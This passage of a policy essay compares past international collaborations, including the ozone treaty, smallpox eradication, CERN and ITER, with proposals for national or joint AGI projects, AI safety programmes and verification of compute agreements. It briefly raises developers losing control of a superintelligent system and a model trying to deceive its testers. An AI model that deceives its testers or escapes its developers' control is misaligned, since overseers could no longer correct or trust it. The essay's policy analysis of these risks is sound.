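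The protocol dealt with this by banning trade in CFCs, and later in some products containing them, with countries that had not joined. In the simple race between two countries, a country that stays out while the other joins gets 4, instead of the 3 it would get by joining. If a trade ban lowers the outsider's payoff by 1.5, to 2.5, joining becomes the better choice. The ban has no effect if neither country joins, so both would still be stuck with 1. The negotiators therefore needed a large group to start together, and the protocol took effect only once at least eleven countries with two thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it.

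Poorer countries also objected that they had done little to cause the problem and could not easily afford the replacements. The protocol gave them ten extra years to comply, but China and India still stayed out. In 1990, richer countries agreed to a fund that would pay the additional cost of switching. It began with $160 million for three years, rising to $240 million if China and India joined, and both did within two years.

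By the late 1970s, companies had substitutes for CFCs in spray cans, but not for every use in refrigeration and electronics. Chemical firms such as DuPont developed many of the missing substitutes after 1987, when the Montreal Protocol guaranteed a market for them. Governments agreed to the treaty before all the substitutes were ready, but they knew enough to expect them. Some substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, which a 2016 amendment now limits.

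Checking compliance was also fairly easy, because CFCs mix into the air and anyone can sample it. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Researchers used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers and the emissions fell. The ozone layer should return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

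### Climate change

States have so far had much worse results on climate change than on ozone, although their success with ozone made climate change look solvable. A few dozen companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, whereas almost every business and household uses fossil fuels, and some governments depend on selling them.

The Global Apollo Programme of 2015 tried to avoid a fight over emission cuts by making clean power cheap. O'Donnell wrote in Project Syndicate that only 2 per cent of the world's research spending went on clean energy, and that the programme would double it. If every country had contributed 0.02 per cent of its national income, the total would have been about $15 billion a year. He thought the plan would work only if China and India backed it.

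Governments never set up the programme in that form, but in November 2015, at the start of the Paris climate conference, twenty of them, including China, India and the United States, launched a looser version called Mission Innovation. Each promised to try to double its public spending on clean energy research within five years, which would have raised the total from about $15 billion a year to $30 billion. Each chose its own starting figure and its own definition of clean energy, and none faced a penalty for missing the target. By Mission Innovation's own count, its members were spending roughly $5 billion to $6 billion a year more by 2020, little more than a third of the increase they had aimed for. The second phase, which began in 2021, dropped the promise to double spending.

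Yet the price target was largely met. By 2024 most new solar and onshore wind plants could produce electricity more cheaply than new fossil fuel plants, though often without the storage needed for a steady supply. Prices fell mainly because Germany and other countries had subsidised early buyers and Chinese factories then made solar panels in enormous numbers. China did this largely to build an export industry, so competition between countries achieved much of what O'Donnell had wanted from a joint programme.

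Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels still reached a record in 2025. Cheap solar power has helped slow their growth, but it does not force existing coal plants to close, and it does little to cut emissions from steelworks or aircraft. The Montreal Protocol combined substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals with a legal duty to stop using those chemicals and a penalty for countries that stayed out, and no climate agreement has had both such a duty and such a penalty.

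### Can governments repeat the successes?

Oliver Letwin, a former British cabinet minister, thinks governments could cooperate much more often if they aimed for less. In *Special purpose international collaboration* (King's College London, 2023), he proposes forming groups of states outside the United Nations, each to work on one shared problem, while leaving all existing institutions in place. Any state could join, whatever its values at home, and would have to accept only the rules needed for the task. Letwin says the groups should stick to their original purpose and not wait for the United States or China.

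Letwin expects the two great powers to join later, if only to stop each other from gaining influence. He argues that enemies can work together, since India and Pakistan both belong to the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional security body. He cites as successes a naval partnership against terrorism, which grew from 12 countries in 2001 to 34 in 2021, and the group of six powers that coordinated policy on the Balkans in the 1990s. He would start with an international protocol on AI, and he admits that nobody knows whether the idea would work.

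The historical cases support part of Letwin's argument. All five projects had a narrow purpose, and none required its members to share political values. CERN began without either superpower and later attracted scientists from both. But the case for leaving the UN is weak. Letwin complains that the WHO's structures have "massively impeded" it, yet the WHO ran the smallpox campaign, and the UN's environment programme organised the talks that produced the Montreal Protocol. His best example, the naval partnership, also has a great power at its centre, since an American admiral commands it.

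A few countries can build a laboratory without the great powers and let them join later. But a few countries could not have eradicated smallpox while it was still spreading in India, or saved the ozone layer if the United States had kept making CFCs. For problems like these, Letwin needs to give reluctant countries a reason to join, and the wish to limit a rival's influence may not be enough. The Montreal Protocol used offers of money and the threat of trade restrictions to persuade them.

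Joint efforts are more likely to succeed when members can reach the goal with methods they already have or can confidently expect, and when each gains by doing its part. The smallpox and ozone efforts met both conditions. These matter more than a clear goal, which even disappointing projects such as ITER have. ITER's members gain from their contracts, but they are building something nobody has built before. With climate change, each country pays the full cost of its own cuts and gets only a small share of the benefit.

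Security may matter even more. None of the five projects required a government to give up anything it thought it needed for its defence, so they are poor evidence about arms control, where the Baruch Plan failed on this point. They are also a biased sample, like the best-known national crash programmes, because all five are famous.

### Does joint science build trust?

Nobody can tell how much CERN improved relations between France and Germany, although supporters of scientific cooperation often claim that it has this effect on governments. French and German physicists worked together there soon after the war, but in the same years their governments were also merging their coal and steel markets and facing a common Soviet threat.

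The campaign to eradicate smallpox is better evidence that rivals can work together without trust than that working together creates it. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated well on it for more than a decade, but they remained enemies, and the cooperation had little visible effect on anything else. An international commission certified the end of smallpox on 9 December 1979, and the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan about two weeks later. The cooperation did not remove the danger from smallpox itself either. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme who moved to the United States in 1992, said that the Soviet military had kept tonnes of the virus ready for use as a weapon.

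Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 tested these ties again. Andersen (2026), in *Därför fortsätter samarbetet mellan ryska och europeiska forskare*, reports that the EU suspended Russia from its main research programmes, and that CERN ended Russia's observer status and ruled out new joint work. CERN let its cooperation agreement with Russia lapse in November 2024, but kept its ties with an international institute at Dubna, near Moscow. The European Space Agency gave up a Mars mission with Russia months before launch.

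ITER kept Russia as a member. Andersen explains that members may leave, but the others cannot expel them. In June 2026 ITER signed a new agreement with the Kurchatov Institute, Russia's leading nuclear research centre, to cooperate on research, training and information exchange. In December Alain Bécoulet, ITER's deputy head for science, said that the project could not go on without Russia, which supplies just over 9 per cent of it, including components that no other member makes. Век's *Россия обеспечивает более 9% стоимости реактора ИТЭР и поставляет уникальные компоненты* (2026) took his remark from the Russian state news agency TASS. Both Bécoulet and TASS had reasons to stress Russia's importance, but Andersen also says that Russia contributes specialised technology as well as money.

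American and Russian crews have also gone on sharing the International Space Station since 2022, because the Russian section provides much of the propulsion and the American section much of the power. Joint projects seem to have survived where the partners could not easily replace each other, and to have ended where they could. ITER's members contribute by supplying parts, which slowed the project down but also made it hard to break up.

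Scientific exchange may change scientists' views even if it doesn't change what their governments do. Thousands of Russian scientists and science journalists signed an open letter against the invasion of Ukraine in its first days. Those who had worked abroad may have been more willing to sign, but they had no influence over the decision to invade.

Some European politicians now see the dependence on Russia as a risk. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) describes a dilemma for the EU, which wants fusion as a strategic technology but still relies on Russian expertise for it. According to Andersen, several members of the European Parliament have asked whether the EU plans to phase out that reliance. If it does, the project's other members will find it easier to manage without Russia, and Russia will have less reason to stay.

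## Does the analogy fit a national AI project?

Most official American calls for a Manhattan Project for AI have proposed a national project, with China as the rival. In its November 2024 annual report, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made 32 recommendations. The first was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, the commission used AGI to mean systems that are at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". The commission also wanted multi-year contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for the supplies they would need.

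The commission cannot spend money or give orders, and Congress has not set up the programme. But the comparison caught on, and by February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, was calling the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, 2026).

### What the government set up instead

In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Genesis Mission, a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), requires the Energy Department to build a platform that combines government supercomputers, commercial cloud computing and federal scientific data. Researchers will use it to train AI models for particular sciences and create AI agents that test hypotheses and automate experiments. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 problems for the platform,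 in fields such as fusion and biotechnology, and 270 days to try to show it working on one of them.

The Genesis Mission order provided no new money and made the work depend on funds Congress had already approved. By July 2026 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to 278 projects, chosen from over 5,000 applications (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). That averages about $18 million a project, whereas Groves put more than 80 per cent of his budget into two sites. The mission looks more like a large research grant programme in which AI is a tool for other sciences, and the order does not direct the department to build AGI.

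The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced in October 2026, has a more modest job than its name suggests. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three other officials. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes its job as coordinating federal work on AI, and says it answers to Trump and his chief of staff. Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) relayed a report that it would have 120 days to assess the technology's risks and opportunities. That period began on 15 October, so it ends in mid-February 2027.

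At its first official meeting, the Super Intelligence Force asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk. One of its leaders is building a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and similar problems to the government. The leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but the meeting did not cover new laws or rules (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The force is building on an accord that AI chief executives signed in September. The accord is voluntary, although Trump calls it "morally binding".

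Private companies, rather than either body, build frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models. The government is one of their customers. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on a June directive says military and intelligence agencies should adapt the best commercial and open-source AI for their own use.

### The case for going further

A government could give one project more compute than any company has. Berg and Ho of the research group Epoch AI estimated in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (2025) that an American national project could complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations (single calculations such as multiplications) by the end of 2027. That is about 10,000 times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, and 500 times as many as any developer had used by mid-2025. Epoch had earlier examined whether companies could reach that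 scale by the end of the decade.

They assumed that the government would take over the private sector's chips and have all the money and political support it needed, and they reached their figure in two ways. The first starts from a budget of $244 billion a year for three years. That is 0.8 per cent of GDP, the share NASA received at the height of Apollo, though only about half of that went to the moon programme. Four fifths of the money buys chips, whose performance per dollar improves by 30 per cent each year. Running the chips for 100 days at 40 per cent of their top speed gives 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. Using the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP, 0.4 per cent, would halve the result.

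For their second estimate, Berg and Ho projected how many AI chips American companies would buy anyway. They got the equivalent of 27 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. In this version, the government would add little hardware and mainly bring the companies' chips under one organisation. They calculate that this would give the largest project four or five times as much compute and bring progress forward by about a year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* has since reported that the record computing capacity at a single site doubles every seven months. At that pace, the largest site would grow four- or fivefold in 14 to 16 months without a national project.

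Berg and Ho's electricity estimate looks too low. They thought the chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average demand, and that gas plants already planned for 2027 could supply it. But their calculation seems to assume that a chip working at 40 per cent of its top speed draws 40 per cent of its full power. Chips in training usually draw much more than that. At full power the same cluster would need about 18 gigawatts, roughly twice the output of those gas plants. Berg and Ho also warn that a war over Taiwan could interrupt the chip supply, and that developers have to do smaller trial runs before a very large one, which takes time however much money they have.

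Supporters of a national project also worry about spies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for such a project in 2024. In *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that AI would become an "utterly decisive military technology" and that around 2026 or 2027 people in Washington would start asking whether they needed an AGI Manhattan Project. He also predicted that officials would eventually find that China had infiltrated the leading American AI companies. A government could vet researchers and guard laboratories as it does for nuclear weapons, whereas a company has to hire quickly and sell to customers worldwide.

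The Manhattan Project is an awkward precedent because Soviet spies got the implosion design out of Los Alamos, despite Groves's guards and his limits on what each worker could know. Theft may matter more for AI. Soviet scientists who had Klaus Fuchs's description of the bomb still had to make their own plutonium, whereas a spy who copies a trained model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, has the finished product and only needs enough chips to run it.

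The third argument is about who decides. Gibbons compares the heads of AI companies with the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. A chief executive can release a model that strangers may later use to design biological weapons or attack power grids, and voters cannot remove that executive. But Gibbons also worries about the president's sole authority, and notes that members of Congress have tried to limit it. A national project could move these decisions from several company heads to one president. If it copied the Manhattan Project's secrecy, Congress and the public might know less about it than they now know about the companies. The argument for public control therefore supports a much more open project than the one Groves ran.

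### How the sums compare

*Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, which Martin and Halina wrote in about 2019, lists funding as one of the five differences. Governments' AI strategies then had budgets of at most about $2 billion, spread over many technologies, and Martin and Halina doubted that any single AI project would get funding on the Manhattan Project's scale in peacetime.

Far more money has gone into AI since then, but it has been spread across the industry rather than spent on one project. Berg and Ho estimated that the hardware for training AI in the United States was worth about $99 billion by mid-2025, and projected that American spending on such hardware would average about $230 billion a year over the next few years.

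| Spending | Amount |
|---|---|
| Manhattan Project to the end of 1945, at today's prices | $35 billion |
| The same share of one year's American output today | More than $250 billion |
| Manhattan Project's peak year, as a share of output today | $122 billion |
| Genesis Mission commitments by July 2026 | More than $5 billion |
| Projected American spending on AI hardware, per year | About $230 billion |

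One year of that projected spending would be more than six times what the bomb cost after inflation, and nearly twice the equivalent of spending in the bomb's peak year. But many competing companies share it, so it does not show that any one project could raise as much as the Manhattan Project did.

Even so, the figures weaken one argument for a national project. In 1942 there was no industry for enriching uranium, and without the government nobody would have built one. American companies are already building AI data centres on the scale of a crash programme, so a government would have to show what it could add.

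### A technology with owners

The economic historian Adam Tooze sees funding as the real difference between AI and the bomb. His Financial Times column, which the newspaper Al Bayan published in Arabic as *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* (Tooze, 2026), calls the Manhattan Project a model of state-run industrial policy. AI grew out of search engines and advertising, at a time when research spending was shifting from governments to companies. Technology firms first paid for it from their own cash and now increasingly rely on Wall Street. Epoch AI's figures support this point, showing that in 2026 the combined investment of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations.

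Tooze thinks this changes how people hear warnings about the technology. The physicists who signed the Franck Report had no financial stake in the bomb, but when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies, spoke of existential risks and asked for limits on the pace of development, many people suspected them of wanting rules that would protect their market position.

His history is right, but how companies have built AI so far doesn't settle whether a government could take over. The Manhattan Project also relied on private firms such as DuPont, which designed and ran the Hanford plutonium works under Groves's orders. Aschenbrenner expects something similar for AI, with the government working through the existing companies much as the Pentagon works with aircraft makers. The harder problem is that AI, unlike DuPont's plutonium, is already sold to millions of customers. A government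 that took over the AI companies would have to decide what happened to their products, investors and contracts.

Some of Martin and Halina's other objections have held up better than others. They argued that the bomb drew on half a century of atomic physics, while nobody understood the principles of intelligence. They treated chess, driving and cake recipes as separate tasks for separate narrow systems, which left no single project to compare with the bomb. A general-purpose model can now play chess and write the recipe, so this objection is much weaker. They also pointed out that the flight of refugees from Europe and wartime conscription had brought most of the relevant experts together to work towards one goal. AI researchers still work for competing firms, and many would refuse to move to a secret government laboratory.

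The fifth difference Martin and Halina identified was urgency. The Manhattan Project's scientists were driven by fear that Hitler would get the bomb first, and Martin and Halina saw no comparable fear in AI. People who now want a national project say that China is a reason for such fear. Whether it is depends on what China is doing. In 1942, the Americans were racing a German programme that had already given up on a full bomb effort.

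Martin and Halina do accept one likeness, because they expect people who build AI to have as little say in what follows as the Manhattan Project's scientists had. That project succeeded as engineering, but the scientists who foresaw an arms race could not stop it or control how the government used the bomb. As an alternative model, Martin and Halina suggest the electrical grid, which private companies built piecemeal and governments later regulated. The grid is a good comparison for AI as a product that spreads through the economy. It is less helpful to a government that fears a rival will gain a sudden military advantage from AI, because nobody expected a better power station to provide one.

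### Would a race defeat itself?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from that fear and argue that it counts against racing to build superintelligence. They grant two assumptions that supporters of a race usually make: the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and governments understand this and care most about their own survival.

One resulting danger is war. To have a decisive advantage over China or Russia, the United States would need the ability to stop them from retaliating with nuclear weapons. A government that expected to lose its power to retaliate might attack American data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman see three ways to avoid this. The rival might not realise what superintelligence would mean, but that contradicts the second assumption. The project might stay secret, but it would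 be too large to hide. Or the rival might think it could still win, but then the race is close and the United States might lose it. The Manhattan Project faced less risk of attack, since Germany and Japan knew little about it and could not have bombed Tennessee.

Another danger is that developers could lose control of the system. Only a very rapid jump in ability would give one country a decisive lead, because other countries would have time to catch up if AI improved gradually. A rapid jump would also give developers the least time to find out whether they could control what they had built, and a system able to defeat a superpower's army would threaten its makers too. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge would gain enormous power at home, and Katzke and Futerman think democratic checks might not survive this.

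They conclude that the two countries are in a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint to racing and will race only if it expects the other to. In the two-country game described earlier, a country got 3 if both held back and 4 if it raced alone. Suppose these dangers cut the value of racing alone to 2. If its rival holds back, a country now does better by holding back too, even with no inspectors. But if the rival races, the country still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. On these numbers, a country should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same.

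A supporter of racing can accept all of this and still disagree, because they believe China will race whatever the United States does. The decision also depends on how likely loss of control is, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on that. A government that put that risk at 1 per cent and the risk of domination by a rival at 30 per cent would have a reason to race, but not if it reversed the two numbers. Their argument also does not apply to a more modest national project, such as protecting existing models from theft.

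Others have continued this argument. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rivals would sabotage the project. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They think any great power can already stop another's attempt to build superintelligence, first by spying and hacking, then by openly attacking power supplies, and as a last resort by bombing data centres. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after mutual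 assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because both would be destroyed. In their view, a huge government compound in the desert would alarm China and be an easy target.

Sabotage has a precedent, since the Allies repeatedly attacked the Norwegian plant that supplied Germany's heavy water. But the Allies were already at war with Germany, whereas a country that bombed an American data centre in peacetime would risk starting a war.

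Supporters can also reply that private data centres are at least as exposed. A government could bury its own, spread the chips over many sites and threaten retaliation. Uncertainty also weakens the deterrent. A country knows when it has been attacked with nuclear weapons, but a government deciding whether to sabotage a rival's AI project would have to guess how close the project was to success, and might strike too early or too late. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that warns of extinction from AI, argued in April 2025 that the scheme needed changes before it would meet the conditions for deterrence. If he is right, the threat of sabotage would slow a race less reliably than Hendrycks and his co-authors hope, but somebody might still try it.

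### The six conditions

The bomb project met all six conditions set out earlier. A national AGI project would meet some of them, and a few depend on choices the government has not made.

The basic science is partly known. Developers have found that models improve fairly predictably with more compute and data, and they have built very capable systems without a theory of intelligence. They are much worse at predicting which new abilities a larger model will have, or how it will behave when unmonitored. Fermi's team could calculate how its reactor would respond before starting it, but nobody can do the equivalent for a superintelligence. This inability to predict behaviour is a bigger obstacle to controlling a system than to making it powerful.

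A national AI project would not have a single object with a clear test. The commission's AGI would have to beat the best people "at every task", and no finite set of tests can establish that. The government could set a more definite target, such as a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, but the run could finish on time and still produce a disappointing model. A narrower goal, such as finding the flaws in the software that runs the power grid, would be easier to test, but the project would no longer be a race to AGI.

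Whether the sponsor is the user depends on what the project is for. The armed forces and intelligence agencies would use a military system themselves, as the army used the bomb. Most users of today's AI models are businesses and individuals, and their payments help fund the next model. A secret project that stopped selling to them would have to replace that income with taxes.

No single authority now controls both money and priority. The Energy Department runs the Genesis Mission under the general leadership of the president's science adviser, and the Super Intelligence Force coordinates agencies that have their own budgets. Congress could change this, and the Defense Production Act already lets the government put its own orders ahead of private ones. Berg and Ho note that officials used the act more than 100 times during the Covid pandemic.

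The United States can certainly afford to try several approaches at once, and its companies are already doing so. Pooling their chips would make one very large training run possible but might leave fewer independent attempts. The Manhattan Project's failure with the centrifuge shows the risk of relying on a few teams. A national project could include rival teams, but each would then get a smaller share of the compute, and the project would lose some of the speed that justified it.

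The last condition, that nobody outside has to consent, holds less well for AI than it did for the bomb. The United States does not need a rival's permission to build, but a rival may be able to interfere. The chips come mostly from factories in Taiwan, which depend on Dutch machines. At home, the government would need the cooperation of researchers who can resign and companies that can sue. Groves could count on wartime patriotism and could keep critics from finding out what he was doing.

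On balance, the Manhattan Project is a reasonable model for building a very large computing cluster quickly but a poor one for reaching AGI, because the government would not know exactly what it was building or when it had finished.

### Is AGI one large push away?

A crash programme for the bomb made sense in 1942 but would not have in 1937, before the discovery of fission. John-Clark Levin and Matthijs Maas asked how anyone could recognise the equivalent moment in AI. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), they argued that researchers might at some point understand the path to AGI well enough to have a clear plan, and that a Manhattan-style effort could then greatly shorten the time to completion. They called this stage the "runway" and wanted researchers to start working out how close the field was to it.

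For the bomb, the nearest thing to such a moment was Frisch and Peierls's 1940 calculation, from which governments learned what they had to make. The American and Japanese AI programmes of the 1980s had no comparable result to work from.

Levin and Maas wrote before the current wave of AI, so their work is more useful for framing the question than for answering it. Today's enormous private investment suggests that many well-informed people think they can see the route to AGI, but it does not prove that a clear plan exists. Unlike a half-built atomic bomb, AI that falls well short of AGI has paying customers, so investors can make money without such a plan.

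Spending on the bomb rose more than a hundredfold after Groves's appointment. If AI has room for a similar build-up, American companies have already started it. Berg and Ho estimate that a national AI project would gain about two years.

A government may start such a project anyway if it believes that one concentrated effort could produce AGI. Levin and Maas expected that belief to change how states behaved, perhaps suddenly, because a country that holds it has less reason to publish its research or negotiate. Atomic physicists began keeping their results secret in 1940, before any government had decided to build a bomb. The commission's 2024 advice to Congress suggests that some people in Washington already thought AGI was close enough to race for.

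## Could a crash programme help countries coordinate on AI?

A government that wanted countries to cooperate on AI could fund a crash programme to make AI safer, build AGI jointly with other countries, or develop ways to check that nobody is breaking an agreement. Money can speed up the engineering for all three, but each also needs other people's consent.

### A crash programme for safety

Samuel Hammond, an economist, proposed a safety programme in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). He wanted the US government to bring together the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and have them disclose their plans in confidence. The government would build data centres with no connection to outside networks, and compel the companies to do safety research together and to train and test risky models inside those centres. Outside scientists would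 get access to large models, and the government would get a platform for training its own.

Hammond proposed classifying AI work by risk, as biologists classify their laboratories. Companies could continue with products based on existing models. To build something slightly more powerful than GPT-4, they would have to disclose the plan and accept outside audits. The largest training runs could take place only in the government's centres.

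Many people who worried about AI in 2023 wanted a pause. Hammond instead wanted the government to train models "far more powerful than what is currently economical by private actors", even dangerous ones, so that scientists could study them years before companies could afford to build them. At best, his programme would have given an early warning. If a model in a sealed facility had tried to deceive its testers, officials could have shown the evidence to other governments, including rivals that doubted the danger.

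He admitted that the project might leap straight to a superintelligence, but he preferred to take that risk under controlled conditions. He thought that if controlling such a system was as hard as the pessimists believed, people were either "dead anyway" or would learn enough to justify shutting everything down. This argument holds only if somebody else would soon have built the same model. Otherwise the project would create the danger years early, when researchers knew less about handling it.

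Hammond's budget is also out of date. He put the cost of training GPT-4 at no more than $200 million and thought a government could preview future AI for several billion dollars. He took the Manhattan Project's cost to be $24 billion and called that "pocket change" for the government. American companies are now expected to spend about ten times that on AI hardware in a year, so a government would have to spend far more than Hammond suggested to see new abilities before the companies did.

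Some safety research suits a crash programme. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models and two human researchers each spent five to seven days on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97 per cent and the people by 23 per cent. If researchers can score ideas automatically, a government can test more of them by buying more computing power.

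Nobody has a comparable score for whether a superintelligence would be safe. Hammond gave an early example of how little researchers understood even small models. In 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4 to write explanations of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older model, and only about 1,000 of the explanations, or 0.3 per cent, accounted for most of what a neuron did. Researchers have better tools now, but they still cannot certify by inspecting a model that it will behave well in untested situations.

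Governments have so far funded safety on a much smaller scale. In July 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute launched an international research fund, the Alignment Project, with £15 million. IFP wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American body that tests advanced models, at least $84 million a year. Hammond's $24 billion is more than 280 times that annual amount.

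The US government could compel American companies to take part, but it couldn't make other countries use the results. Foreign developers would probably copy a safety method that also made models more useful, but each country would be tempted to leave out one that made them slower or more expensive.

A successful safety programme could even make a race more likely. In the two-country game described earlier, the danger of losing control made racing alone worth less than mutual restraint. Research that removed the danger would make racing alone worth more again, so both countries would have a reason to race. The research wouldn't solve the coordination problem, but it might still be worth doing, because a safer race may be better than a slightly less likely but deadlier one.

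### Building AGI together

"CERN for AI" is the usual name for a joint laboratory, but people use it for very different things. In 2017 the psychologist Gary Marcus suggested an international research effort modelled on CERN because he thought neither universities nor companies could solve AI's hardest problems alone. In February 2025 the European Commission compared a planned €20 billion fund for large AI computing centres with CERN, although the fund's main purpose was to help European companies and scientists keep up.

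Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis made a more drastic proposal in 2023. Their Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, would be the only institution allowed to develop the most advanced AI, and its member states would ban such work everywhere else. It closely resembles the Atomic Development Authority that American officials designed in 1946, which was also meant to own everything dangerous in its field.

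A note by the research group Forethought on the Effective Altruism Forum compares an international AGI project with three alternatives. The project would be run by a coalition of democracies that includes the United States.

| Alternative | Advantages of an international project | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| US government project | Limits any one country's power; more legitimate; perhaps a larger lead over rivals | More bureaucracy; secrets harder to protect |
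| Private companies under regulation | More likely to hold a monopoly, which could reduce racing and leave time to manage risks; perhaps better security | More centralised |
| Project led by the United Nations | More feasible; fewer concessions to authoritarian governments; no Security Council deadlock | Less legitimate; less likely to include China, which could lead to a race or a conflict |

Forethought's preferred model is Intelsat, an organisation that the United States and other countries set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. The founders of an "Intelsat for AGI" would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the countries essential to making chips, except Taiwan. Other countries, including China, could join later. Half of the project's compute would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the project would own the models.

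The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares, and the other founders would hold 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to all countries in good standing. Later members and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent, but companies would get no votes. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, and major ones would need two thirds.

On these numbers, the United States could settle every ordinary question alone. With the other founders it would have at least 67 per cent of the votes, just over two thirds, so China and the other latecomers could not block a major decision even if they voted together. Forethought acknowledges that this underrepresents most of the world's people, but thinks the United States might not accept less power.

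In the best case, one project would hold a monopoly on AGI and use it to go slowly. Its managers could stop when a test went badly without worrying that a rival was about to overtake them. The founding countries other than the United States would have half of the chips on their own soil, which might help them stop an American president from using the project to become a dictator.

China has little reason to accept these terms. If it stayed out and kept building, the coalition would be a larger version of a national project, much as British and Canadian help enlarged the Manhattan Project without making it less of a race. CERN attracted scientists from rival countries partly because its work had no military use, but AGI would have many military uses.

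A joint project could also speed up the technology it was supposed to make safe. Berg and Ho expected pooling American chips to bring progress forward by a year, and pooling several countries' chips could bring it forward by at least as much. The members might agree to wait, but they would want results from a machine they had paid so much for.

A monopoly also removes the competitors that now limit what any one developer can do. An international project would put the world's most powerful AI under a single board, and whoever controlled the board would control the AI. Spreading the votes more evenly would reduce that danger, but it would also make American membership less likely and decisions slower. It could also leave nobody really in charge, as happened at ITER.

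A Forethought piece tentatively calls an international project feasible and desirable, but its author has since become more hesitant. He now thinks it more likely that using AI to do AI research will speed up progress only modestly, and that ordinary commercial incentives will lead developers to make AI that does what they intend. He also expects governments to want such a project mainly if they believe an explosion in AI abilities is close, and he now thinks it more likely that American leaders won't believe this.

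Engineers could build the data centres for a joint AGI project fairly quickly, as companies already do. Governments would have to agree on how to divide votes, who may use the models, and what happens to those outside the project. The project would have a monopoly only if nobody else were secretly building AGI, so even a joint project would need verification.

### Counting chips and checking what they do

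Verification of AI agreements usually starts with chips, because training a frontier model takes many thousands of them running for months. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced AI chips. An inspectorate could in principle record each chip as it left the factory and track it to a data centre.

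*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes two ways to confirm that chips are where their owner says they are. Inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips immediately, but only if the data centres let them in. Or a mechanism on each chip could prove its location from a distance. A trusted computer could send the chip a random number, which the chip would sign with a secret key and send back. Signals can't travel faster than light, so if the round trip took two milliseconds, the chip could be no more than 300 kilometres away.

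Countries can know where the chips are without knowing what they are being used for. An agreement might allow a data centre to be used for answering customers' questions but not for training a larger model, even though the same hardware can do both. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report, outlines a scheme in which each data centre would contain simple devices built only for verification, and the countries would set up another data centre that they had all checked and trusted. This second centre could rerun samples of the declared work and report to the governments only whether the results matched.

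A check that reveals only whether a result matched eases the conflict between inspection and security that helped defeat the Baruch Plan, because the inspecting government could not copy the other country's model. It would still learn where the data centres were, but satellites can already find most of the large ones.

The Oxford report finds that governments could verify many agreements without speculative advances and, with a serious effort, could monitor AI work in data centres within a few years. Some other activities are much harder to check. For example, a few researchers with a better algorithm could achieve more with the same chips, and counting chips would not reveal this. Supply records also become less useful as China makes more of its own chips. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November that China was ordering few of the American chips it was allowed to buy while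 it built its own industry, which he thought was many years behind (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

IFP has proposed something close to a crash programme for this work. CAISI and the industry would lead a consortium to build hardware testing sites, run philanthropist-funded prize competitions and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre. Two government research agencies would fund further research, and intelligence agencies would develop ways to monitor other countries' compute without their permission. VELA, the American project to detect nuclear tests, likewise began without waiting for a treaty.

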